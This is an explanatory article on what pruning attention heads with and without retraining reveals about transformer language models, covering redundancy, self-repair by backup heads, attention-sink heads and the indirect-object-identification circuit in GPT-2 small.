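# What pruning with and without retraining shows about attention heads

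## What do pruning with and without retraining each measure?

An attention head is a component of the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Each layer of a transformer has several heads, which run in parallel. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in all. Engineers prune trained models, removing heads to make the models smaller and faster. Researchers also prune heads to study how models work. If a translation model translates just as well without a particular head, that ought to reveal something about what the head was doing.

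How much pruning reveals depends on whether the model is trained further. In pruning without retraining, the researcher removes heads from a finished model and tests it with its other weights (the numbers that the network learned in training) unchanged. In pruning with retraining, the remaining weights are trained further, either during or after the removal. The literature often pools results from the two methods. For example, the review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) groups two well-known experiments under redundancy, although only one of them used retraining. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from finished models without retraining. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, continued to train their model as heads were removed.

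### What a head computes

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token's position. Each layer adds something to these vectors, and the running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and lets later layers use what earlier layers added. A layer normally consists of attention heads followed by a feed-forward block. The block works on each position separately, so only the heads can move information from one position to another.

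A head does this in two steps. For a position i it compares the vector there with the vector at each position j it can see, and turns the comparisons into attention weights aᵢⱼ, positive numbers that sum to 1. Then it averages what it finds at those positions, using these weights, and adds the result to the residual stream at i. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified:

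headₕ(i) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W_V W_O

Here xⱼ is the residual stream at position j. The learned matrices W_V and W_O determine what information the head reads from xⱼ and how it writes that information back to the residual stream, and another pair of matrices determines the attention weights. For example, in "The keys to the cabinet", a head might copy the information that "keys" is plural to the position of "cabinet", so that the model continues with "are".

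Heads in the same layer run at the same time, so they cannot read each other's output, but heads in later layers can. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. This step is linear, so each token's score is a sum of contributions from each head, each feed-forward block and the original token vector. A researcher can therefore say that a head "writes 2 to the right answer". However, real models rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it, by a factor that depends on the stream itself, so removing one head slightly changes the scale of everything else. Elhage and colleagues leave this rescaling out of their analysis, as does the example below.

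### Removing a head

To remove a head, the researcher multiplies its output by a number mₕ, the mask or gate:

xᵢ ← xᵢ + Σₕ mₕ headₕ(i)

The head runs normally when mₕ = 1, and when mₕ = 0 zeros replace its output, so the rest of the model runs on a residual stream without the head's contribution. Michel and colleagues used masks of this form. Some researchers replace the output with its average or another value instead of zeros, and the choice can change the result. Below, m is the list of masks for all the heads in a model, and **1** is the list in which every mask is 1.

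### The two losses

Let θ stand for all the model's weights and L(θ, m) for its average error on some test data, so that lower is better. Loss without retraining is then

L(θ, m) − L(θ, **1**)

Both terms use the same weights, so any difference between them comes from the mask. This makes the difference easy to interpret, though limited in what it shows. Studies that report accuracy instead of error do the same subtraction with the sign reversed.

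Loss with retraining is

L(θ_T, m) − L(θ'_T, **1**)

To get θ_T, the researcher starts from θ, sets the masks to m and trains the remaining weights for T more steps. The researcher gets the weights of the tuned unpruned control, θ'_T, by training the full model from the same θ for T steps on the same data. If T is zero, both sets of weights are still θ and the formula gives the loss without retraining.

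The difference between the retrained model and the original, L(θ_T, m) − L(θ, **1**), equals the loss with retraining minus what the full model would have gained from the extra training, (L(θ, **1**) − L(θ'_T, **1**)). Without the control, a pruned model can therefore match or outperform the original even though removing the heads did real damage.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, show how large this gain can be. They trained a model with the Llama-3.1-8B architecture on 200 billion tokens and cut it to about half its size in several ways. One method, FLAP, kept 20 of the 32 heads in each layer and also removed more than half of each feed-forward block. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 68.6% for the full model and 48.6% straight after the cut. Retraining the pruned model on 50 billion tokens raised its accuracy to 67.0%, and retraining it on 500 billion raised it to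 70.7%, two points above the full model. This doesn't show that the full model was better off without those heads, because the pruned model had seen 700 billion tokens in total and the full model only 200 billion. The full model would very probably have improved too with another 500 billion tokens of training.

Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, ran the control, though on image classifiers and with single weights instead of heads. They repeated the whole pruning procedure, with the same number of steps and the same schedule of learning rates (the size of each training step), but removed nothing. For the network VGG-16, the resulting full model was as accurate as the pruned models that kept more than 1% of their weights. The gain that earlier work had attributed to the smaller size therefore came from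 the longer training. The result reversed on data with deliberately wrong labels, where the control did worse than pruning on 9 of 13 benchmarks, so one cannot guess in advance how the control will come out.

Pruning papers often don't report how the full model scores after the same extra training as the pruned one. Voita and colleagues report 29.62 BLEU (a 0 to 100 score for overlap with human translations) for an English–Russian model with 75 of its 144 heads left, against 29.6 for the full model, but they don't include this control. The pruned model may be no worse than an equally trained full model, or it may be a few tenths of a point worse. Comparisons between pruning methods have the same kind of problem. *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (2023) describes increasingly strict comparisons, which match the starting model, then also the length of fine-tuning, then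 also its learning-rate schedule. It finds that most pruning papers match only the starting model.

The amount of retraining, T, matters as much as the control does. Xu and colleagues also trained small models of the same shape from random weights, using as many tokens as the pruned models got in retraining. With 10 billion tokens, the FLAP model was 16.4 points ahead of the model trained from random weights. With 500 billion, it was 3.8 points ahead. The more retraining a pruned model gets, the less its score depends on what it inherited, and the closer the experiment comes to measuring how good a network with fewer heads can be. A loss measured with retraining therefore means little unless the study states T.

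### Fine-tuning before the removal

Fine-tuning means further training that starts from already trained weights. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, first learns from general text by filling in missing words, and researchers then fine-tune it on a particular task. Michel and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI, where the model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and then set the masks to zero at test time. Despite the fine-tuning, this is pruning without retraining, because all the training came before they removed any heads. Both terms of the formula therefore use the same θ, the fine-tuned weights.

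Whether an experiment counts as pruning with retraining depends on the order of the steps. *Know What You Don't Need* (2020) compared several orders on BERT. Removing heads after fine-tuning gave clearly worse results without retraining than with it. The study also removed heads before fine-tuning, which counts as pruning with retraining because the remaining weights learn the task without those heads. *Picking the Underused Heads* (2023), on dialogue summarisation, includes both kinds of experiment, masking heads in a finished model in one and during fine-tuning in the other.

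A study can involve training and still count as pruning without retraining. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) runs an optimiser for 1,000 steps to learn which heads to switch off, but the optimiser adjusts only the gates, m, and leaves all the model's weights, θ, frozen.

### Three claims about a head

People who say that a model "does not need" a head may mean any of three things. The simplest is that the model's current output does not depend on the head, so removing the head does not change it. Another is that the output hardly changes because another head compensates within the same run. The weights stay the same, but a later head receives a different residual stream and so writes something different. Researchers call this self-repair, and they call the head that compensates a backup head. The third is that the model has spare capacity, meaning that its other weights could learn the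 head's work with further training.

If removing a single head doesn't reduce performance, that is good evidence that the output doesn't depend on the head, meaning it would be the same without it, but poor evidence that the head was idle. Other components may have compensated for the removal, which is called self-repair. Philosophers of causation call this kind of case preemption. Two causes are each enough for an effect, but one acts while the other is a backup, so the effect still happens if the one that acted is removed. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) applies the idea to neural networks, with backup heads as an example, and points out that a search that tests components one at a time will find only small effects in such cases.

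### An invented model with three heads

Consider a hypothetical model with three heads and no feed-forward blocks, where the only output of interest is the score for the right answer. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) uses real models of this type, in which the score is the sum of the contributions from the heads and the token vectors. In this example, the token vectors contribute nothing.

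Head A writes 2. Head B, in a later layer, writes 0.9 × (2 − A's output). Head C writes 0.

Multiplied out, B's rule is 1.8 − 0.9 × A's output. B gets the fixed 1.8 from elsewhere in the text and subtracts most of whatever A wrote. This is less artificial than it looks, because Elhage and colleagues saw hints of real heads that read something from the residual stream and write back its negative. While A is in place, B's two parts cancel.

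| Heads removed | A writes | B writes | C writes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A | – | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| B | 2 | – | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |
| A and B | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| A and B, then C trained | – | – | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Removing A lowers the score by 0.2, so the output depends on A. But this drop understates A's role in the full model, where A supplies the entire score of 2. If B's factor had been 1 instead of 0.9, removing A would not have changed the score. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) mentions BERT heads that seem to encode certain semantic relations but whose removal may do no harm, and takes this as a sign that the model does not use the knowledge. That inference would be wrong for A if B's factor were 1.

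Removing B alone does not lower performance, and neither does removing C alone. Michel and colleagues call a head "redundant given the rest of the model" when performance without it is comparable, which describes both heads even though they are very different. The difference appears when A is removed first. Removing B then lowers performance by 1.8, while removing C still has no effect. This supports self-repair by B, and B's output confirms it by rising from 0 to 1.8 when A is removed, with no change in weights. Removing A and B together lowers performance by 2, ten times the sum of the drops from removing each alone.

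Removing A and B lowers the score to 0, and training C then raises it to 1.9. This shows spare capacity, because C's weights can learn the work. It is no evidence that C did any of that work before, and C wrote 0 in every run until the training began. Comparing only the 2 before pruning with the 1.9 after retraining could suggest that A and B hardly mattered, although the original model scores 0 without them. Something like C occurs in real models. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) describes heads that attend only to the marker at the start of the text and so add almost nothing to the residual stream. Removing them barely affects the results, but resetting them and training for a few minutes gets them working again.

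The 0.1 gap between 2 and 1.9 can't be taken as the loss with retraining until the full model has had the same number of extra training steps. If this control still scores 2, the loss from removing A and B is 0.1. If it rises to 2.4, the loss is 0.5, even though the pruned model's score is still 1.9.

Suppose we prune only A, and retraining raises the score from 1.8 to 1.9. B may have raised its factor from 0.9 to 0.95, or C may have learned to write 0.1. Both changes give the same score, so to find out which head raised it, we have to look at what B and C write after retraining.

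## What follows when a trained model does just as well without a head?

Papers on attention heads from 2025 and 2026 still cite Michel and colleagues as evidence that transformers have more heads than they need. Michel and colleagues took two trained models and removed heads in three ways: one at a time, all but one in a layer, and cumulatively across the whole model.

### The 2019 experiments

One model translated English into French. Its encoder processed the English sentence, and its decoder wrote the French one. It had six attention layers within the encoder, six within the decoder, and six that let the decoder read the encoder's output (encoder-decoder attention). Each layer had 16 heads, for a total of 288. The other model was BERT, with 12 layers of 12 heads, fine-tuned on MultiNLI.

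The complete translation model scored 36.05 BLEU. Michel and colleagues removed the 96 encoder heads one by one, and only 8 of the removals changed the score significantly (p < 0.01). Four of those raised it. The largest loss was 0.53 BLEU and the largest gain was 0.24. With 96 tests at that threshold, about one removal would appear significant by chance, so 8 may be a slight overcount. Most BERT heads could also be removed individually with little effect on accuracy.

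Next, Michel and colleagues reduced one layer at a time to its single best head and left the other layers intact. BERT lost at most 0.96 points of accuracy, and no layer's loss was significant. Most layers of the translation model also lost little, but reducing the last encoder-decoder layer to one head lowered the score by 13.56 BLEU, more than a third. These figures somewhat understate the losses, because the best head was picked on the same sentences used for testing. With separate sentences for picking and testing, the loss in the last encoder-decoder layer grew to 18.89 BLEU, and half of the translation model's 18 layers changed significantly, though still none of BERT's did.

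For cumulative removal they needed an order, since nobody can test every combination of 288 heads. They ranked heads by

Iₕ = average over examples x of |∂L(x)/∂mₕ|

where L(x) is the model's error on x and mₕ is the head's mask. The derivative measures how steeply the error changes when the mask moves slightly away from 1. Taking the absolute value keeps examples where the head helps from cancelling examples where it hurts. One forward and one backward pass per example gives the score for all heads at once. Michel and colleagues then removed the lowest-scoring 10% of heads, then the next 10%, and so on. Performance held until about 20% of the heads were gone from the translation model and 40% from BERT, and then fell sharply. On a sentiment task BERT could lose up to 60%.

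Removing heads in order of their individual effects gave worse results than using the gradient score. The effect of removing a single head was therefore a poor guide to the effect of removing many together.

### Why single removals do not add up

In the encoder, the published effects of removing heads one at a time do not add up to the effect of removing many together. The 96 individual effects sum to a gain of about 2.6 BLEU, so if they were additive, deleting all of the encoder's attention would improve the translations. But the score fell to around 30 when Michel and colleagues removed 80% of the encoder's heads. The mismatch is smaller in the encoder's first layer, where the 16 individual effects sum to a loss of 0.40 BLEU, but reducing the layer to its best head lowered the score by 1.31.

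Let Δ(S) be the rise in error from removing a set of heads S. Two heads a and b interact when

Δ({a, b}) − Δ({a}) − Δ({b})

is not zero. One source of interaction is a backup head, like head B in the invented model. But heads can interact even when each of them writes exactly the same thing in every run, because the model turns scores into probabilities with a curve that flattens out.

Suppose there are two possible answers, and two heads each add 3 to the right answer's lead over the wrong one. A lead of d gives the right answer a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), which is 99.8% with both heads, 95.3% with one and 50% with neither. Removing one head lowers the probability by 4.5 points, and removing both lowers it by about 50. Removing only one head doesn't change accuracy, because the right answer is still the more likely one.

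The gradient score doesn't capture these interactions either, because Michel and colleagues define it with every head in place. It only helps choose which heads to try removing, and the evidence about joint removal comes from testing the model without them.

### What "redundant given the rest of the model" means

Michel and colleagues conclude that at test time "most heads are redundant given the rest of the model". Read literally, this claim is about removing one head while keeping all the others, so it could be true even of a model that breaks when any two heads are removed. They could remove any one of 88 of the 96 encoder heads (92%) without a significant change, but could remove only about 20% of the model's heads together.

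The phrase fitted both B and C in the invented model, so it also leaves open what the head was doing. Whether performance counts as "comparable" depends on how small a difference the test can detect. These experiments would usually have missed a real loss of 0.1 BLEU.

Redundancy in this sense develops during training. Michel and colleagues repeated the cumulative removal on a smaller German–English model at successive epochs, or passes through the training data. In the first two epochs, the score fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, regardless of which ones they were. From the tenth epoch on, the model could lose up to 40% of its heads and keep 85–90% of its score.

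### When the test data do not exercise the head

Even if a model does just as well without a head in all of these tests, whether the head is removed alone or along with others, the head may still matter for text outside the test set.

Michel and colleagues note that their test sets were specific and rather small, so they repeated the single removals on a second, different test set for each model. The effects on the two sets correlated at above 0.5, and the heads that mattered most on one set tended to matter on the other. This supports the claim that some heads are important in general. It is weaker support for calling the rest unimportant, because at a correlation of 0.5 the effects on one set account for only a quarter of the variation in effects on the other.

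A head can matter for only some kinds of text. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, zeroed head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B, a Meta model from 2023. The model's error barely changed on Wikipedia articles but rose clearly on code from GitHub. A researcher who had tested only on Wikipedia would have classed the head as useless.

The same thing can happen with hundreds of heads at once. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro looked for heads that GPT-2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model, does not need for predicting Wikipedia text. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average error per token, for which lower is better. Removing 729 of the model's 1,200 heads improved perplexity from 10.08 to 9.16 on Wikipedia text that they had not used to choose the heads, so by the usual standard these heads were redundant even as a group.

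They then tested the pruned model on passages that GPT-2-XL had memorised from its training data. A passage counted as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. The full model did this for 5,540 passages and the pruned model for 473, a fall of 91.5%. With 16 tokens the fall was 94%, and with 50 tokens it was 77%. So the 729 heads did affect the model's output on text that the Wikipedia test did not cover.

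The fall exaggerates how much the model changed, because one wrong token in 32 is enough for a passage to count as not reproduced. The pruned model reproduced about 8.5% of the passages, which is what a model that got each token wrong about 7% of the time would do if errors were independent. The model still changed much more on memorised text than on other text. The average gap between the scores of its most likely token and the runner-up fell from 7.68 to 3.86 on memorised passages, but only from 2.02 to 1.76 on others.

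The result also doesn't mean that the 729 heads store the memorised text. When the two researchers removed 729 heads at random, the model reproduced even fewer passages, 330 on average, but its perplexity rose to 146.82, so it had become bad at predicting text in general. When they chose heads by their effect on a different benchmark, LAMBADA, they got a different set of 558 heads, and removing those cut the reproduced passages to 1,133. Memorisation seems to depend on many heads across the model. The experiment does rule out the claim that the 729 heads, taken together, do nothing.

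### Heads that attend to the first token

Even before removing a head, researchers sometimes have reason to suspect that it is inactive. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy at some position still has to put its weight somewhere. In many models, that weight goes to the first token, usually a marker for the start of the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Guo and colleagues found that the vector a head reads from the sink token is typically much smaller than the vectors it reads from other tokens. When a head puts nearly all its weight on a vector near zero, its output is also near zero.

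Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, used this pattern to choose heads for removal. For a text of n tokens, numbered from 0, they gave each head the score

S = (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢ₀

which is the average attention that the head pays to the first token. They computed it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, for open models including Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Removing any single high-scoring head barely changed MMLU accuracy, while removing low-scoring heads sometimes lowered it. The high-scoring heads were mostly in the later layers. In Llama's early layers, though, scores were also fairly high and removals did occasionally reduce accuracy.

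They define a sink head by its high score and by "near-zero functional sensitivity under ablation", so removing one sink head does little by definition. Their pruning experiment is more informative because they chose heads by score alone. They removed the highest-scoring heads together, leaving the first and last layers intact, and did not retrain the model. The table shows the results of removing 12.5% of heads. Multiple choice is the average accuracy on eight benchmarks, GSM8K is a set of school maths problems that take several steps to solve, and perplexity is measured on Wikipedia text.

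| Model | Multiple choice | GSM8K | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.8% → 64.1% | 39.2% → 26.3% | 10.21 → 11.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% → 66.9% | 49.1% → 44.5% | 7.71 → 11.25 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.9% → 64.3% | 86.1% → 31.7% | 17.31 → 19.87 |

On multiple choice, the format of the exam that supplied the scores, accuracy fell by less than one point in every model, but Qwen3-4B lost more than half of its accuracy on GSM8K. Removing 25% of the heads from Llama-3.1-8B raised its perplexity to 20.55, while its multiple-choice average fell only to 63.1%. The heads may have been inactive during MMLU questions and active in step-by-step arithmetic, or the removals may have done slight damage everywhere, which hardly shows in a single multiple-choice answer but accumulates over a long calculation. The published scores fit both explanations, and under either one the heads as a group were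 doing something.

The first-token score did better on GSM8K than two standard ways of choosing heads, one based on weight size and one that also uses activations. So the score is useful for pruning, even though it doesn't single out heads that do nothing.

### Measuring what the head writes

Attention to the first token is indirect evidence that a head is inactive, because a head affects the model through what it adds to the residual stream. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 scores for inactivity on 14 models. For each input, they zeroed the heads that a score marked as inactive and measured MMLU accuracy. Using attention to the first token, they could zero fewer than 5% of heads on average while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. Using the best of the other scores for each model, they could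 zero about 12%. The most reliable score was the average size of the head's output, divided by the average for its layer.

This score was also steadier across datasets. To mark 15% of the heads in one OLMo-2 model as inactive, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to set the threshold for first-token attention at 0.077 on MMLU and 0.265 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. The threshold for relative output size was 0.457 on MMLU and 0.435 on PIQA. At these thresholds, though, a head could count as inactive with an output almost half the size of its layer's average. The model may do just as well on MMLU without such a head, but the head is certainly producing output.

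Heads with similar attention to the first token can also differ in how their removal affects accuracy. Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, removed heads one at a time from Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that takes video, audio and text. Removing a head with a first-token score of 0.78 lowered accuracy on one part of their benchmark by 3.4 points, while removing another with a score of 0.76 raised it by 0.9 points.

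Work on image models suggests why. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues found that heads with the same sink pattern in the model DINOv2-G can be either silent or broadcasting. The vector a silent head reads from the sink is less than a fifth of the normal size, so the head writes almost nothing. A broadcasting head reads a vector of normal size and adds nearly the same thing to every position. Replacing the sink's vector with zeros made little difference for silent heads but clearly changed the model's internal representations for broadcasting ones. The proportions of silent and broadcasting heads may well be different in language models.

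*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports a similar test on language models, which set the vector that heads read from the first token to zero and left everything else in place. Performance barely changed, whether this was done in all heads or only in those that gave the first token more than 75% of their attention on average. This is better evidence of silence than removing the whole head, because it isolates what the head takes from the first token. It doesn't test the head's remaining attention, which may go to tokens that matter.

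The sink can be useful even when the head writes nothing. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that in Mistral-7B, taking a head's attention off the sink and spreading it over the last 64 tokens did more harm than zeroing the head. Without the sink, the head adds noise to the residual stream.

A head may also appear inactive because it responds only to a particular kind of input. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) considers a task in which a model must act only when a trigger appears. It proves that any single-layer model with standard attention that solves the task almost perfectly must put nearly all its attention on a fixed sink token at every non-trigger position. Such a head would look idle on any text without the trigger. Averages can hide its activity even when the trigger is present, since a head with a first-token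 score of 0.9 may put no attention on the first token at one position in ten.

A credible case that a head does nothing therefore requires its largest outputs, as well as its average output, to be close to zero on prose, code, arithmetic and memorised text. Performance on all of these must also hold up when every such head is removed at once. Sok and colleagues tested a wide range of tasks but chose heads by attention alone. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured outputs but tested the removals only on multiple-choice questions.

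## How can removing a working head leave no visible effect?

Because of self-repair, removing a head that contributes most of a model's answer can leave the output almost unchanged, as happened with head A in the invented model. The best-studied real case is in GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of the sentence.

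### The heads that write the name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out which heads produce this behaviour. Their main measure was the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences built from templates, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of them.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. To measure a head's direct contribution, they replaced the signal it sends to the output with the one it sends when the sentence contains three unrelated names, and kept the other heads fixed. The logit difference fell most when they did this to heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from 0), which they call name mover heads. At the last position in the sentence, these heads put 59% of their attention on "Mary" on average, and they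 copy whichever name they attend to.

Earlier heads direct the name movers' attention to "Mary". At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has already appeared. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 carry this information to the last position, where it turns the name movers' attention away from "John". Like the name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to the right name, but they lower its score. The full circuit, the set of parts that together produce the behaviour, has 26 heads.

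### Removing the name movers

Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers at once, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they searched the damaged model for heads with a direct effect, they found others writing the name. They kept the eight strongest that did not belong to another group, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary, and called them backup name movers. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, while others attend at least as much to "John" as to "Mary".

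In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how work shifts between heads. They replaced the name movers' outputs with zeros on a single sentence template, where the intact model's logit difference is 2.57. The table shows how much each group of heads contributes directly to the logit difference.

| | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
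| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The removal takes away 2.52, but the model's logit difference falls by only 0.28. The eight backups write 1.11 more than before and the other 133 heads write 1.17 more, so together they restore about 90% of the loss, with the backups supplying only about half of the repair. The backups already wrote 0.57 in the intact model.

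When backup heads compensate for removed name movers, the weights do not change, unlike in recovery through training. If the researcher restores the name movers, the backups return to their old output. The loss without retraining is therefore what remains after the other heads have compensated.

The backup heads compensate more as the name movers contribute less. When Gong and colleagues scaled down the name movers' output in steps of 25%, the size of the backups' output rose steadily, ending 15% above normal. To check that the backups cause this compensation, they removed the name movers and held the backups at the output they have in the intact model. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, only about half of the 1.11 that the backups add, perhaps because later heads also adjusted.

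Removing heads in groups (co-ablation) reveals what the backups hide:

| Heads removed | Sum of the separate drops | Drop when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing only the three name movers doesn't reveal the backups, because the drops from removing each one separately add up almost exactly to the drop from removing all three. The two groups look equally important when judged by the drop from removing each group, although the name movers write more than four times as much. The dependence shows only when all 11 heads are removed, which does 1.9 times the damage that the separate drops predict. The intact model's logit difference of 2.57 makes the right name about 13 times as likely as the wrong one. That ratio falls to about 10 without the name movers and about 3.6 without either group. The model still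 prefers the right name on 71% of prompts with all 11 heads removed, so other parts also contribute to the answer.

Backups also complicate the usual test of a circuit, which is whether it performs the task when researchers knock out every head outside it. Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit reaches 87% of the full model's logit difference. A smaller circuit without the backups and the two suppressing heads comes even closer, within 0.1 of the full model. But when the researchers removed the same heads from the small circuit and the full model, the full model often kept much more of its performance. They therefore also ask for completeness, meaning that the circuit and the model should respond alike to the same removals. Even the 26-head circuit falls short of this standard. The full model's original logit difference was 3.56, and an automated search found sets of heads whose removal left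 a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model.

### How common self-repair is

McGrath and colleagues named the phenomenon the Hydra effect in 2023, after the monster in Greek myth that grows new heads when it loses one. According to Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), the 2023 experiments removed whole attention layers and used one dataset of factual prompts. Rushing and Nanda then tested single heads on ordinary text.

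Rushing and Nanda compare two quantities. A head's direct effect (DE) is what it writes to the score of the correct next token. If nothing else in the model responded to the removal, that score would change by exactly the change in the head's direct effect. Whatever is left over is self-repair:

self-repair = Δscore − ΔDE

For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score and removing the head lowers that score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

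"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" measured self-repair for each head in Pythia-1B, EleutherAI's open model, by replacing the head's output with its output on unrelated text. The test used a million tokens of the model's own training data. It was repeated on other sizes of Pythia, on GPT-2 and on Llama-7B, mainly looking at the 2% of tokens where each head has its largest direct effect. In every family, the rest of the model partly made up for the loss of many heads in the later layers. So self-repair is not limited to one artificial task or to removing a whole layer.

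The repair is much less consistent than in the indirect-object task, though. Removing a repaired head still lowered the score noticeably on average, and the amount of repair varied greatly between heads and also between tokens for the same head. On some tokens the repair was larger than the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head. For other heads, the size of the direct effect was not clearly related to the damage from removal. McGrath and colleagues had seen the same lack of correlation with whole layers, and Rushing and Nanda had expected single heads to behave more simply.

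Rushing and Nanda think repair does limited harm to circuit research because it is incomplete. A few heads matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out even if repair hides a large fraction of their effect. The argument is weaker for heads near the cut-off, and it fails where repair is nearly complete, as it is for the name movers.

### Repair by rescaling

Part of the repair involves no other head or neuron at all. Before a model computes its scores, it divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. A head that supports the correct token usually writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. S then falls to a smaller value S′, and the division enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda derive the change in the correct token's score for a head with nothing after it:

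Δscore = (S/S′ − 1) × score + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the score is 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.20 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. A 2% change in scale matters this much because it applies to the whole score, not just the head's share.

This explains why they found repair even for heads in the last layer of Pythia models. These models run attention and the feed-forward block side by side, so only the rescaling comes after a last-layer head. For one head in Pythia-160M, S fell on 91% of the tokens examined when they replaced the head's output with output from other text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros. Across models, they estimate the contribution of rescaling at about 30% of a head's direct effect, after capping each value between 0 and 100%. They treat this figure as rough, and elsewhere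 in the paper they describe it as a share of the repair, which is a different quantity.

Rescaling is a minor factor for the name movers. When Gong and colleagues removed heads while holding the scale factors at their values from the intact model, the eight backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance.

### Heads that stop suppressing the answer

A second mechanism works through parts of the model that were lowering the right answer's score. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of the two heads that lower the right name's score, head 10.7, in *Copy Suppression*. On ordinary text, earlier layers often predict that a word from the context will come again. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, they predict "love". Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" because the model is about to predict it, and lowers the score of "love" as the next word, which makes "war"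 more likely. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except this behaviour, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

On the indirect-object task, the name movers predict "Mary", so heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the score of "Mary". Without the name movers there is much less to suppress, and the two heads stop subtracting. To find how much of the repair this explains, McDougall and colleagues compared what each later head c wrote to the logit difference before the removal, x_c, with what it wrote afterwards, y_c. The share of one head is

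(y_c − x_c) / Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the later heads. The two suppressing heads together account for 39%. The paper is inconsistent about the removal itself, with all three name movers in the text but only those in layer 9 in a caption. The figure still fits the measurements by Gong and colleagues, in which heads other than the eight backups supply about half of the repair.

Heads that suppress predictions also compensate for each other. If head 10.7 is missing, the prediction it would have lowered is still there when head 11.10 runs, so head 11.10 lowers it more and restores the suppression.

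Single neurons in the feed-forward blocks can also partly make up for a removed head. Rushing and Nanda describe a part that adds x to a score and a later part that responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x. Head B in the invented model did the same with 0.9 in place of 0.7. In Llama-7B, whose last feed-forward block has 11,008 neurons, the strongest single neuron made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. Which neurons do this depends on the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

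### Backup heads that read the missing output

When the name movers are removed, the backups start copying a name that they had mostly ignored. McDougall and colleagues found that when a name mover copies a name, its output makes later backup heads attend less to that name and later suppressing heads attend more. Removing the name movers reverses both effects, so the backups attend more to "Mary" and copy it, and the suppressing heads attend less and subtract less.

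Most backups must respond mainly to something in the name movers' output other than the prediction "Mary" itself. When McDougall and colleagues removed from that output only the direction in the residual stream that raises the score of "Mary", most backups hardly reacted. The study does not identify what they respond to instead.

This account can't cover all eight backups. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in layer 9, the same layer as two of the name movers and before the third, so they can't read any name mover's output. Removing the name movers therefore doesn't change what these two heads output, and their larger measured effect must come from later steps such as the rescaling. The four backups in layer 10 can read the output of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 but not 10.0, and only the two in layer 11 can respond to all three.

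### Conditional co-ablation

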